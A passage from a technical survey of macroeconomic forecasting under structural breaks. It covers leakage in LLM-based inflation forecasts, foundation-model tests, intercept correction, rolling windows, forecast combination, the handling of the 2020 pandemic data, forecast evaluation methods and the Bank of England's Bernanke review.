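Leakage is harder to avoid with language models such as ChatGPT, whose training text includes years of discussion of what happened in 2021. Stevanović tried to work around it by comparing each model's forecasts under different prompts. He asked ChatGPT and Claude Opus 4 to forecast inflation in 2021 from the data available at four dates that year. In some prompts he asked the model to answer as an economist who had worked through the 1970s, and in others as one whose career began in the mid-2000s.

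With January's data, the "experienced" economist forecast 3.87 percent on average and the "young" one 2.42 percent. The gap widened to 1.70 percentage points in April and shrank to 0.38 by October, as both forecasts rose towards the actual figure. In surveys of US households, people over 60 similarly expected more inflation than people under 40 in early 2021.

Stevanović's conclusion about the gap between the two forecasts depends on the assumption that knowledge of the outcome raises both by the same amount and so cancels out. This assumption could be wrong because the experienced economist's description mentions the oil embargo and inflation of the 1970s, which many later articles compared with 2021. If those words led knowledge of the outcome to raise that forecast by 1.5 points, while the other rose by only 0.5, one point of the gap would come from this knowledge. Stevanović thinks this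 is unlikely, partly because the gap shrank over the year while the training data stayed the same.

The experiment is therefore evidence about how an assumed past changes a forecast. It can't show that either model would have forecast the surge in real time, because the assumption allows any amount of leakage in the forecasts themselves. Newer and more capable models have the same problem with 2021, since their training data also extend past the event.

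### Tests without leaked data

Researchers can prevent leakage by training a model on artificial data. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib and Tan (2025) estimated a theoretical model of the economy on the early part of their data and used it to generate millions of artificial histories. They then trained the kind of network used in language models on those histories. This method compensates for the small number of real observations, but the artificial histories contain only the kinds of crisis that the theoretical model can produce.

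Carriero and colleagues took a broader approach with their own small foundation model, MacroCast. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series unrelated to real data, some with sudden steps, spikes and switches between regimes. For each month from August 1999 to December 2024, they then trained it further on data simulated from models of the US economy. They estimated those models only on that month's data vintage, the version of the statistics available at the time. The extra training took about nine minutes per vintage.

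One month ahead, the flexible model's root mean squared error was 2.9 percent smaller than that of a first-order autoregression for the median of 123 US series. At twelve months it was only 0.5 percent smaller. The gains for employment were much larger, at 25 percent one month ahead and 10 percent at twelve months. The gain for unemployment was 4 percent at one month but had disappeared by nine months.

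The benchmark autoregression was harder to beat than a standard equilibrium-correction model. Carriero and colleagues converted series such as unemployment and the federal funds rate into changes before forecasting them, so the benchmark's forecasts did not revert to an outdated average level.

MacroCast's advantage over the autoregression was greatest when the economy was changing fastest. In 2008 and 2009 it forecast employment, unemployment and the federal funds rate much more accurately, while in calm periods the autoregression was hard to beat. This is the best evidence so far that a flexible model can help during a break it wasn't trained on. But MacroCast received new data every month, so most of these were forecasts of how the crisis would continue after it had begun.

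The advantage did not hold in every break. MacroCast did much worse than the autoregression on the federal funds rate in 2022 and 2023, when the Federal Reserve raised it steadily and a forecast that continued the recent trend worked well. It also did worse on unemployment between 2022 and 2024. Carriero and colleagues left out forecasts for January to June 2020, so the test omits the most abrupt break of the period. The design may also contain some hindsight, because the people who put sudden steps and regime switches in the artificial data already knew about 2008 and 2020.

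A live test rules out hindsight about the outcomes because nobody knows them when the forecasts are made. Since June 2025, researchers at the Swiss National Bank have recorded daily forecasts from a range of foundation models for 11 exchange rates, share indices and government bond yields. *Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Dass, Racheter and colleagues, 2026) reports the first 11 months. The table shows each method's median root mean squared error relative to a standard statistical model, so a figure above 1 means a larger error than that model's.

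| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.99 |
| No change, with or without drift | 1.00 |
| TimeGPT | 1.05 |
| TimesFM | 1.11 |
| Chronos 2 | 1.11 |
| Moirai | 1.16 |
| MOMENT | 2.37 |

No family of foundation models beat the simple methods overall. The largest exception was for the euro area's one-year government yield, where Chronos 2 had a 29 percent smaller error 96 business days ahead. But Dass and colleagues compared many combinations of model, series and horizon, so some apparent successes are probably luck. Training the models further on the series they had to forecast usually made them worse.

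These results are weaker than most in earlier studies, and leakage in those studies may be one reason. Another is that daily exchange rates, share prices and bond yields are unusually hard to predict, so a no-change forecast is difficult to beat with any method. The test also lasted only eleven months and gives little evidence of how the models would perform in a crisis like that of 2008.

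## Adjusting a forecasting model after a break

A forecaster who missed a break can still avoid repeating the error every year. The methods range from a simple subtraction to models whose coefficients change every month, but all give recent data more weight. The forecasts then respond sooner to real changes, but they also respond to noise.

### Carrying the latest error forward

As a formula, intercept correction is:

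corrected forecast = model's forecast − latest error

In the yield example, yields have settled at their new mean of 2.5 percent, but the old model keeps forecasting 3.0 percent. Subtracting the latest error of 0.5 percentage points moves the next forecast to 2.5 percent, which is right on average.

For longer horizons, the forecaster must also decide how often to apply the correction. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) compares several rules. These rules give very different results when applied to the five-year yield forecast, where the average outcome is 2.5.

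| Use of the 0.5-point error | Five-year forecast | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.18 | 1.68 |
| Subtract it from the first year's forecast only | 3.98 | 1.48 |
| Subtract it each year, halving it every time | 3.69 | 1.19 |
| Subtract it from the fifth year's forecast only | 3.68 | 1.18 |
| Subtract it in full each year | 2.50 | 0.00 |

Only the full yearly correction removes the bias, because the model pulls each year's forecast back towards 5.

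The cost comes from noise. The latest error is the bias plus that year's unpredictable movement, and the correction carries both into the next forecast. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the mean squared errors one year ahead are:

without correction: bias² + σ²

with correction: 2σ²

If there has been no break, the bias is zero and the correction doubles the error variance. The correction reduces the mean squared error only when the squared bias is larger than σ². With a bias of 0.5 points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, it leaves the mean squared error unchanged even though the break is real. The threshold is the same at five years, because the bias and the noise carried over by the full yearly correction grow by the same factor, about 3.4. But the possible gain and loss are both much larger. Without a break, the correction would raise the variance of the five-year error from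 about 0.6 to 3.4.

Subtracting the average of several recent errors reduces the noise. With four errors, the correction adds only a quarter of σ², so it improves the forecast once the bias exceeds 0.25 points. But the average removes the full bias only if all four errors come from after the break. If only the latest one does, it removes just a quarter of the bias.

### Differencing the model

Another way to deal with an outdated mean is to remove it from the equation. The old yield model can be written for two successive years:

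yield(next year) = 1 + 0.8 × yield(this year)

yield(this year) = 1 + 0.8 × yield(last year)

The 1 contains the old mean, since it equals 0.2 × 5. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels it:

yield(next year) = yield(this year) + 0.8 × [yield(this year) − yield(last year)]

If the yield has fallen from 2.7 to 2.5 percent, the differenced model forecasts 2.34 percent. Intercept correction gives the same number, and Castle and colleagues show that the two methods are equivalent one step ahead. Both methods also extrapolate noise. If noise lifts the yield from 2.5 to 3.0 percent, the differenced model forecasts 3.4, while a model with the correct mean of 2.5 would forecast 2.9. A smoother version replaces the latest values with averages over several recent periods. As those averages lengthen to cover the whole sample, the forecasts return to those of the original model.

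A forecaster can also difference the data before estimating the model. A simple VAR in differences forecasts that each variable will grow at its average rate, with no return to a long-run relationship. Clements and Hendry find that differencing helps if the long-run relationship shifted before the forecast. If it shifts afterwards, the VAR in differences has the same bias as the equilibrium-correction model.

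None of these devices predicts a break. In the year the mean drops, the yield starts near 5, the model forecasts 5 and the average outcome is 4.5. Earlier errors averaged zero, so the devices have nothing to correct. They also fail when a break reverses. If the mean goes back to 5 while the yield is at 2.5, the old model's forecast of 3.0 is right and the corrected forecast of 2.5 is too low. Castle and colleagues compare the devices to insurance, with extra variance as the premium.

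### Two British tests

Clements and Hendry tested the corrections on UK wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated an equilibrium-correction model on data to the end of 1979, just as a new government was changing economic policy, and made forecasts up to three years ahead for the period through early 1993. The table gives the results for hourly earnings in percent, with root mean squared errors calculated from the averages and standard deviations of the forecast errors.

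| Forecast | Overshoot, 1 year | Root mean squared error, 1 year | Overshoot, 3 years | Root mean squared error, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.6 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| Latest error | 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| Average of last four errors | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| VAR in differences | 1.9 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

Carrying the latest error forward removed about two-thirds of the three-year bias but made the forecasts less accurate, because the noise built up over twelve quarters. The VAR in differences was still heavily biased at three years but had the smallest error.

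Castle and colleagues also included adjusted models when they tested one-quarter-ahead forecasts of annual UK growth from early 2008 to mid-2011. They estimated the models on data from 1958 to 2007.

| Forecast | Average overshoot | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.13 | 1.65 |
| Autoregression with intercept correction | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| VAR | 1.21 | 2.04 |
| Differenced VAR | 0.02 | 1.14 |
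| No change | 0.11 | 1.61 |
| Average of 12 methods | 0.44 | 1.16 |

The VAR produced some of the worst forecasts, and the differenced VAR uses the same estimated coefficients. Both adjusted models also beat the no-change forecast comfortably, so the old coefficients still contained useful information once the outdated averages were removed.

The gain is larger than the theory of a single shift would suggest. Intercept correction should have increased the scatter of the autoregression's errors, but their standard deviation fell from 1.20 to 0.97 points. This is probably because annual growth rates in neighbouring quarters share three of their four quarters of data, and the recession lasted more than a year, so a large error was usually followed by a similar one. Correction works well in those conditions even if average growth has not changed permanently. For quarterly growth, which has no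 such overlap, correction still cut the autoregression's root mean squared error by 31 percent, but it left over 40 percent of the bias and beat the no-change forecast by only about 2 percent.

The test has at most 14 forecasts for each method, all from one recession. It also uses the figures available in July 2011, whereas a forecaster in 2008 would have calculated each correction from early estimates that statisticians later revised. When Castle and colleagues applied the same correction to UK unemployment, which had not shifted, it made the forecasts worse.

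### Old data or scarce data

Instead of adjusting the forecasts, a forecaster can re-estimate the model on recent data alone. Old data bias the estimates after a break, but a few years of new data give imprecise ones. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, derive the point at which the two samples forecast equally well. For a simple average of independent observations, new data alone are better when:

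size of the shift > σ × √(1/old observations + 1/new observations)

Suppose yields vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the sample has 40 years from before the break. If the mean falls by 2.5 points, a single new year is a better guide than the average of all 41. If it falls by 0.3 points, the forecaster needs nine new years before discarding the old ones improves the forecast. In practice, yields are persistent, so each year adds less information and the wait would be longer.

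Many breaks are too small to act on. In a large collection of macroeconomic series, Boot and Pick found that a standard test detected two to three times as many breaks as mattered for forecasting. Forecasts that allowed for only the breaks that mattered were more accurate than forecasts that allowed for every break the test detected.

The rule assumes that the forecaster knows the date of the break. Several methods avoid the need for a date by reducing the influence of old data automatically:

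- A rolling window gives equal weight to the latest *m* observations and none to the rest.
- Exponential weighting multiplies an observation's weight by a constant below 1 for each period of age.
- Window averaging makes a forecast from every possible window that ends today, then averages the forecasts.

The next table shows how quickly each method's estimate of the mean would adjust, ignoring noise, if the mean fell to 2.5 percent after 40 years at 5 percent.

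| Years since the fall | All data | Ten-year window | Exponential weights (0.8) | Average over all windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.94 | 4.75 | 4.50 | 4.74 |
| 5 | 4.72 | 3.75 | 3.32 | 4.14 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.77 | 3.71 |

If the mean had not moved, the ten-year window would have given a less precise estimate than the full 50 years, with a standard error of 0.25 points instead of 0.11.

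The best window also changes over time. *Forecasting GDP in the presence of breaks*, a study by the Bank of England researchers Kapetanios, Price and Stone, found that soon after the crash, forecasters did best by relying almost entirely on the latest three years of data. Later, longer samples worked better again. A three-year window suits only small models. Three years of quarterly data on 20 variables contain 240 numbers, while a VAR that uses four past quarters of each variable has 1,620 coefficients in its equations alone.

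A short window can also make forecasts worse if the break falls inside it. *SynForecast* (2026) adds a sudden shift in level to artificial monthly series and compares the forecasts with those for the same series without the shift. A neural network that used only the latest 18 observations was almost unaffected by shifts before that window but did much worse when the shift fell inside it. An exponential smoothing method fitted to the whole history did far better with a shift six months before the forecast.

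No method has consistently forecast best in comparisons on real data. *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) tested these methods on many UK and US series. It also tested monitoring, in which the forecaster checks repeatedly for a break, waits for some new data after finding one, and then gradually shifts weight from a full-sample model to a post-break model. Monitoring brought only small improvements, because small breaks are hard to detect and detection comes late. Window averaging was sometimes the most accurate method and lost little accuracy when there was no break.

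Later methods try to use whatever information the data contain about the break date. Altansukh and Osborn (2022), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, find all the dates at which a break could plausibly have occurred, make a forecast from the data after each date, and average the forecasts. The method averages over many dates when the break is small, but a large break leaves few plausible dates, so the result is much like a forecast from a single post-break window. The method generally forecast well in simulations and for US productivity growth. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) instead rejects a long window when its estimate differs too much from that of a shorter, more recent one.

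### Keeping the old data and modelling the change

A forecaster can also keep the whole sample and let the coefficients change. In a time-varying-parameter model, each coefficient follows a random walk:

coefficient(t) = coefficient(t−1) + random change

The method estimates from the data how large the random changes usually are, and therefore how far one forecast error should move the estimate. In the simplest case, a moving mean plus noise, the method eventually becomes exponential weighting with a rate estimated from the data. The moving-mean models that improved forecasts of US bond yields belong to this family.

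Other models keep the coefficients fixed within a regime and let them jump between regimes. These models need an assumption about the coefficients after the next jump. Suppose a yield has had three regimes, with means of 10, 7 and 4 percent. Some models draw the next mean from a distribution based on all past regimes, centred near 7, while others centre it on the latest regime, at 4. Three regimes provide little evidence for choosing between these assumptions.

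*The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) compared models of both kinds with simpler ones on 60 series. No method was best in every case, and rolling windows often did well. Models with breaks tended to have smaller root mean squared errors, but models without them often did better when Bauwens and colleagues scored each model's whole range of likely outcomes.

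If the dates of past breaks are known, the forecaster can add a term for each one, but accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of term. In a model of UK unemployment, Castle and colleagues replaced a shift in the level in 1974 with a change in persistence at the same date. This reduced the root mean squared error of forecasts made from 2010 onwards from 0.65 to 0.40 percentage points. In a model of UK wage growth, however, terms for past breaks raised the error from 1.9 to 3.4 points. Allowing persistence to change reduced it only to 2.6, and a plain autoregression did better, at 1.7.

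### Combining forecasts

Combining forecasts spares the forecaster from having to choose one method. The simplest combination is an equal average. In the yield example, averaging the old model's 3.0 with a no-change forecast of 2.5 gives 2.75 and halves the bias. With two unbiased forecasts, A and B, the weight on A that minimises the mean squared error is:

weight on A = (variance of B − covariance) ÷ (variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance)

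The variances and covariance are those of the forecast errors. If the variances are 1 for A and 4 for B and the errors are uncorrelated, A gets a weight of 0.8, and including B still improves the combined forecast. If the covariance is 1, A gets all the weight because including B no longer improves the forecast.

Equal weights are hard to improve on. With 30 forecasters, the best weights depend on 465 variances and covariances, too many to estimate reliably from a few dozen past forecasts. Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, add that professional forecasters use much the same information and tend to be wrong about euro-area growth in the same direction. Lee and Seregina separated the shared part of the errors from each forecaster's own and let the weights change between regimes. This improved on equal weights, but the method deals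 only with breaks that have already happened.

If every forecast shares an error, combining them with weights that add up to one cannot remove it. Similarly, combination worked only moderately well in the UK growth test because four of the 12 methods still pulled growth back to its old average. Those four account for nearly all of the combined forecast's overshoot of 0.44 points. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) corrects the combined forecast itself, using the fact that each error tends to resemble the previous one. This correction made the theoretically best weights competitive where they had performed poorly.

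### The extreme observations of 2020

The pandemic created the opposite problem, because the newest data were the least typical. A forecaster who made a no-change forecast of US unemployment for May 2020, then corrected it by adding April's 10-point jump, would have predicted about 25 percent.

Such a month can also distort a model's coefficients for years. *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2020) estimates that shocks to the US economy were about 17 times their normal size in March 2020, 70 times in April and 20 times in May. Least squares minimizes squared errors, so April alone could weigh as much as 4,900 ordinary months, in a sample of 378 months. The paper's VAR gave explosive, meaningless results when these months were treated like any others.

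Their solution is to add a scale factor, *s*, to the model's shocks:

data(t) = prediction from past data + s(t) × shock(t)

The factor *s* is 1 before March 2020, takes a separate estimated value in each of the next three months, and then shrinks back towards 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by *s* turns it into an ordinary VAR in which the extreme months have very little weight. Dropping those months gave almost the same coefficients.

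Lenza and Primiceri objected to dropping the data from spring 2020 when making forecasts, because a model estimated without those data treats the following months as normal and gives too narrow a range of likely outcomes. In 2020 they wrote that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that it may do so.

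Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, tested the simpler approach in real time. They estimated a VAR for 11 US series on data to January 2020 and left it otherwise unchanged. Each month from April 2020 to August 2021, they published forecasts that started from the latest figures. The model did badly in the second quarter of 2020. In April the data did not yet show how severe the downturn was, and by June the model projected the huge shocks too far into the future. From July its forecasts were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters.

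They recommend leaving out March to June 2020 and using the data from July onwards. When they applied Lenza and Primiceri's method to their own model, the central forecasts were similar, but the ranges turned out far too wide because the scale factor shrank slowly. If the factor starts at 20 in May 2020 and its excess over 1 falls by 20 percent a month, shocks a year later are still expected to be 2.3 times their normal size. But in May 2020 nobody knew how soon the economy would calm down, so a wide range was a reasonable forecast at the time.

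Leaving out four months works because it is clear which months were abnormal. In their model of monthly UK output, Castle and colleagues likewise replaced the terms that had led to bad forecasts with one term for March 2020 and another for April, which in effect removes those two months from the estimation. They concluded that such modelling can require judgement.

More recently, researchers have looked for methods that do not need a list of bad months. Many VARs already let the size of shocks change over time, but they usually treat such changes as long-lasting, so two or three extreme months can widen the forecast range for years. Schorfheide and Song credit Carriero, Clark, Marcellino and Mertens with a remedy that also allows for brief outliers and fat-tailed shocks. *Exploring Monetary Policy Shocks with Large-Scale Bayesian VARs* (2025) combines fat-tailed shocks with time-varying coefficients,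 on the grounds that changing coefficients and volatility alone may not be enough to handle the 2020 data.

Researchers have not agreed on a standard way to treat the figures for 2020 and 2021. *Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) warns that discarding them as outliers could lose important information. Its software lets users keep the figures, or treat those for production and other real activity as missing and estimate them from prices and financial data. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026) compares forecasts made from the end of 2020 by 19 models, only one of which uses Lenza and Primiceri's scale factors.

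## Evaluating forecasts across a break

The methods for adjusting a forecast did well in some tests and badly in others, often depending on which years the test covered. In the invented example below, two models forecast output growth for 80 quarters, including eight quarters of crisis. The figures for each model are mean squared errors.

| Period | Quarters | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
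| Calm | 72 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Crisis | 8 | 9.00 | 4.00 |
| Whole test | 80 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

Model A wins narrowly over the whole test, although its typical error in the crisis is 3 points and Model B's is 2. If the test had started ten years later, with the same crisis but only 32 calm quarters, B would win, with an average of 1.60 against 2.12 for A. The result therefore depends on how many calm years the test includes.

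Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, compares the Federal Reserve's forecasts of US growth three quarters ahead with those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Both were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007 and far too high in the recession. The survey underestimated the downturn more, but the Federal Reserve then overestimated the recovery more. Both sets of inflation forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980, so an average error for the whole period would hide both biases. Rossi recommends measuring accuracy over shorter periods instead of relying on one average.

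### Testing for a forecast breakdown

Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a breakdown as forecasts that are significantly worse than the model's fit to past data. Their test compares the two directly:

1. Estimate the model on the data available at some date and calculate its average loss on those data. The loss can be the squared error.
2. Forecast the next period and calculate the loss once the outcome is known.
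3. Subtract the first figure from the second. The difference is the "surprise loss".
4. Repeat this for every forecast date, then test whether the average surprise loss is above zero.
5. Test whether information available at the time of each forecast, such as earlier surprise losses, predicts later ones. If it does, the forecaster could have had some warning.

In the yield example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the average squared error on the old data is 0.25. After the mean falls by 2.5 points, the one-year forecast is also biased by 0.5 points, which doubles the average squared error to 0.50 and makes the average surprise loss 0.25. Squared errors vary a lot from year to year, so if the noise follows a bell curve, the forecaster needs about 24 years of errors before the average surprise loss is two standard errors from zero. The average signed error reaches that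 distance in about four years. A test based on squared errors can detect many kinds of failure, but it is slow to detect a steady bias.

Overfitting can also produce a surprise loss without any break. A regression with eight coefficients and 40 observations has an average squared error about 20 percent below the true noise variance on its own sample, and about 20 percent above it on new data. Its average squared error would therefore be about 50 percent larger on new data than in sample even in a stable economy, and anyone testing for a break has to allow for that gap.

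Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to the Phillips curve, a model that uses unemployment to predict US inflation. They found a forecast breakdown and linked it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve responded to the economy. The central bank's response can make the model's forecasts wrong even if firms set prices as before. Suppose inflation normally rises from 2 to 2.5 percent when unemployment falls a percentage point below normal. If the central bank foresees this and raises interest rates just enough to prevent it, inflation stays at 2 percent and the forecast of 2.5 percent is too high. Rossi warns that, for this reason, simple statistical models may fail to predict the variables that policymakers target.

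A forecast breakdown is therefore different from a structural break. Larger shocks alone can cause a breakdown, and the offsetting breaks in Hendry and Mizon's simulation did not cause one. Rossi concludes that forecasters should test their forecasts rather than look for breaks in the coefficients.

### Tracking relative accuracy over time

A fluctuation test applies the same idea to a comparison between two models. The tester subtracts one model's squared error from the other's in each period, averages the differences over a moving window, and divides each average by its standard error. Plotting these values over time shows when each model was more accurate. With so many windows, one is quite likely to pass the usual threshold of two standard errors by chance, so the test uses a higher threshold, often nearer three.

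In the example with Models A and B, an eight-quarter window gives a difference of −0.6 in calm years and +5 in the crisis. A 20-quarter window that contains the whole crisis gives only +1.6, because it also includes 12 calm quarters. A shorter window shows the crisis more clearly but contains fewer errors, so its average is less reliable.

The number of crisis observations is a harder limit. If the differences in those eight quarters have a standard deviation of 8, the standard error of their average is 2.8, and a lead of 5 is only 1.8 standard errors from zero. Errors in neighbouring quarters also tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty is greater. Monthly data would give 24 observations, but they would all come from the same crisis.

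Even when one method clearly forecasts better than the others, the result applies only to that episode. The best methods for forecasting UK unemployment differed between the 1940s, the 1970s and the years after 2008. Rossi cites a review by Ng and Wright, which found that the indicators that would have helped predict the Great Recession differed from those that helped in normal times.

### Data, benchmarks and horizons

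A fair test gives each model only the data that had been published when the forecast was due. The first figures for 2008 understated the slump, so testing a model on revised figures would give it information that was not available at the time.

The tester also has to choose which vintage of the outcome data to use, and neither the first figures nor later ones are clearly right. Later figures contain more information, but they can also reflect new definitions. In 1999, US statisticians began to count business and government spending on software as investment. Largely because of changes made that year, estimated growth from 1992 to 1998 rose by 0.4 percentage points a year, which forecasters in 1992 could not have anticipated. CBO uses the latest data. Its root mean squared error for two-year growth forecasts is 1.3 percentage points with those data and 1.2 with the first data available after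 the forecast period. That difference is small, but the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) finds that its growth and labour market forecasts look better against the first figures than against later ones.

Benchmarks matter just as much. The neural-network comparison, for example, lacked a no-change forecast, which would have done about as well on bond yields. The Bank compared its own forecasts with an autoregression, a Bayesian VAR, a mechanical run of its main structural model and a survey of outside forecasters. None would have beaten the Bank over the past decade, and all became less accurate after 2020. The Bank reasonably infers that greater volatility caused much of the decline in accuracy, but the comparison can't rule out a mistake that all the methods share, such as expecting inflation to return to target too quickly. *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at BoE*,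 another study of the Bank's record, adds a no-change forecast to the comparison.

Results should also be reported separately for each horizon and subperiod. CBO's root mean squared error for inflation is 1.1 points over two years but only 0.6 over five, partly because short-lived swings cancel out in a five-year average. The samples also differ, since the two-year figure includes the forecast of early 2021, which had the largest error in the sample, while the five-year forecasts stop in 2018. Signed errors show whether forecasts were too high or too low, which root mean squared errors do not. For example, the Bank's forecasts of unemployment have been too high since 2015, even though no rival method was more accurate overall.

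Finally, researchers should not choose a model by its results in the test period. If a researcher tries 20 useless models, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of appearing to beat the benchmark, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will appear to do so. Testing on data not used to fit the models does not solve this problem if the researcher reports only the best result.

### Replacing assumptions with outcomes

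A conditional forecast needs two scores, one for the forecast as published and one for the model once its assumptions are corrected. The evaluator reruns the original model with the actual values of the assumed variables and splits the error:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − rerun) + (rerun − outcome)

Suppose a bank forecasts inflation of 3 percent on the assumption that energy prices will stay flat, but energy prices soar and inflation reaches 9 percent. If rerunning the forecast with actual energy prices gives 6 percent, half of the error of −6 percentage points comes from the energy assumption and half from everything else.

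The Bank of England has broken down its error in forecasting UK inflation, which peaked at 11.1 percent in late 2022, more than 8 points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021. Energy prices explain around half of the error, and other global factors explain most of the rest. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, describes the calculation. Staff put the actual paths of energy prices and other assumptions into the models used in August 2021, then did the same with world export prices. The models produced too small an effect from export prices, so staff estimated an additional effect by examining which consumer prices had risen. This last step used hindsight, so it helps explain the error but does not show that the original models were sound.

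Taylor thinks it is unfair to blame forecasters for assumptions that nobody could have known were wrong, and compares it to marking one week's homework with another week's answers. This defends the models well, but a household planning its budget for 2022 needed to know what inflation would be, whatever energy prices did, and for that purpose the published error is the relevant one. The corrected score also doesn't explain why the Bank's medium-term forecasts of inflation and wage growth were repeatedly too low after 2022. The Bank considers a lasting change in how firms set prices and wages a possible reason.

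The method works less well when policy reacts to the forecast. The Bank's forecasts assume that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets, but rates rose further than that because inflation was so high. Suppose a central bank forecasts 4 percent inflation, raises rates in response, and inflation turns out to be 2 percent. A rerun with the actual rates also gives 2 percent, so the model looks perfect. It may have been right that inflation would otherwise have been 4 percent and that the increase would remove 2 points. But inflation might have been only 3 percent without the increase, which then removed 1 point, and the model's two errors cancelled out. As with the 2009 stimulus, nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy, so the rerun cannot show which explanation is correct. Replacing an assumption with the actual value works much better for variables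 such as world gas prices, which a British inflation forecast hardly affects.

A poor assumption can also bias a forecast in less obvious ways. Taylor argues that market interest rates have recently included a risk premium, so they are higher than the rates investors expect. Using them made policy in the Bank's forecasts look too tight, which should have pulled inflation below the 2 percent target in the second and third years. But the published forecasts ended near 2 percent because they implicitly included extra demand that never arrived. Taylor partly attributes a run of one-sided errors from February 2025 to February 2026 to this.

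### Turning past errors into uncertainty bands

Forecasters usually base their margin of error on their own record. CBO's five-year growth forecasts have a root mean squared error of 1.2 points. In February 2023 CBO forecast average growth of 1.9 percent, with about a two-thirds chance that the outcome would be between 0.6 and 3.1 percent.

Bias in past errors inflates the root mean squared error, so CBO switches to the two-thirds spread if the average error is at least 0.3 times the root mean squared error. At that ratio, bias accounts for 9 percent (0.3²) of the mean squared error. To calculate the two-thirds spread, CBO sorts the past errors, removes the highest sixth and the lowest sixth, and measures the range of the rest. It then puts half of that range on each side of the forecast.

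For two-year forecasts of the 10-year Treasury yield, the ratio is 0.5. The two-thirds spread is 1.2 points, so the band is 0.6 points on either side instead of 0.8. CBO leaves the forecast at its centre uncorrected for bias. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same average and scatter as in the past, the two bands would contain these shares of outcomes:

| | Band of ±0.6 | Band of ±0.8 |
|---|---|---|
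| The bias continues | 54% | 68% |
| The bias has ended | 61% | 75% |

The narrower band makes sense only if the bias has ended, and even then it is slightly too narrow in this calculation. If forecasts remain too high, the wider band that CBO rejected gives almost exactly the stated coverage. CBO's record cannot show which case applies, because that depends on whether forecasters have caught up with the change in interest rates.

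Checking a band is also slow. Out of 20 independent forecasts, a two-thirds band should contain about 13 outcomes, but any number from 9 to 17 would be unsurprising. A band that covered only half of outcomes would usually produce a count in that range too.

### Events with no precedent

About one outcome in three should fall outside a two-thirds band, so a single surprise does not prove the band wrong. It is harder to judge how far outside the band an outcome might fall. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next error will exceed all of the previous 40 is 1 in 41. Those 40 errors contain almost no information about how much larger it could be, and after a structural break even the 1 in 41 chance no longer holds. The New York Fed's bands before 2008 had the further problem of being based on calm years.

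Including a crisis in the record of forecast errors helps only with later forecasts. If 40 past errors have a root mean squared error of 1 point, adding an error of 5 points raises it to 1.26 points. The uncertainty band therefore widens only after the event it failed to cover, perhaps just as the economy is calming down.

A density forecast is more detailed than a band because it gives a probability to every range of outcomes. It can therefore include a small chance of a deep recession even if the central forecast shows steady growth. A common way to score density forecasts is to add up the logarithms of the probabilities the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gave an outcome almost no chance shortly before it happened receives a very poor score.

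Suppose one forecaster gives a deep recession a 2 percent chance every year and another gives it 10 percent. The table shows their total scores over 20 years. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Deep recessions in 20 years | 2 percent forecaster | 10 percent forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | −2.1 |
| 1 | −4.3 | −4.3 |
| 2 | −8.2 | −6.5 |

Which forecast scores best largely depends on a single recession. Density forecasts are useful because they require forecasters to state how likely they think a disaster is, but 20 years of results provide little evidence of whether that probability was right.

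### Scenarios and the Bernanke review

In a scenario, forecasters describe a possible event, such as a long interruption to gas supplies, and work out how it would affect the economy, without having to estimate how likely it is. In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, to review its forecasting. *The Bernanke Review* (Aikman and Barwell, 2024) reprints the terms of reference, which included "times of high uncertainty from big shocks and structural change".

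In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) made 12 recommendations on the Bank's models and software, its use of forecasts in decisions, and its communication with the public. He wanted staff to report significant forecast errors and their causes, particularly errors that wrong assumptions could not explain. According to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, he also recommended dropping the fan chart, which shows shaded bands of probability around the central forecast, and making more use of scenarios instead. The Bank accepted all 12 recommendations.

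By early 2026 it had improved how its models treat energy prices and adjusted its estimate of how quickly interest rates affect the economy. In January it published its first Forecast Evaluation Report, along with the code for the statistical tests. Its published forecast, previously the policymakers' "best collective judgement", was now a staff proposal that most of them considered a reasonable baseline. In June, Taylor was still asking for a better model of the labour market and a different assumption about future interest rates.

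The largest visible change came in April 2026, when the Bank published three scenarios instead of a central forecast because of the Iran war. In the mildest, energy prices followed the path implied by futures markets, and inflation peaked a little above 3.5 percent at the end of 2026 before falling back below 2 percent, according to Reuters (2026). The most severe assumed energy prices that staff put at roughly the 95th percentile, based on options prices.

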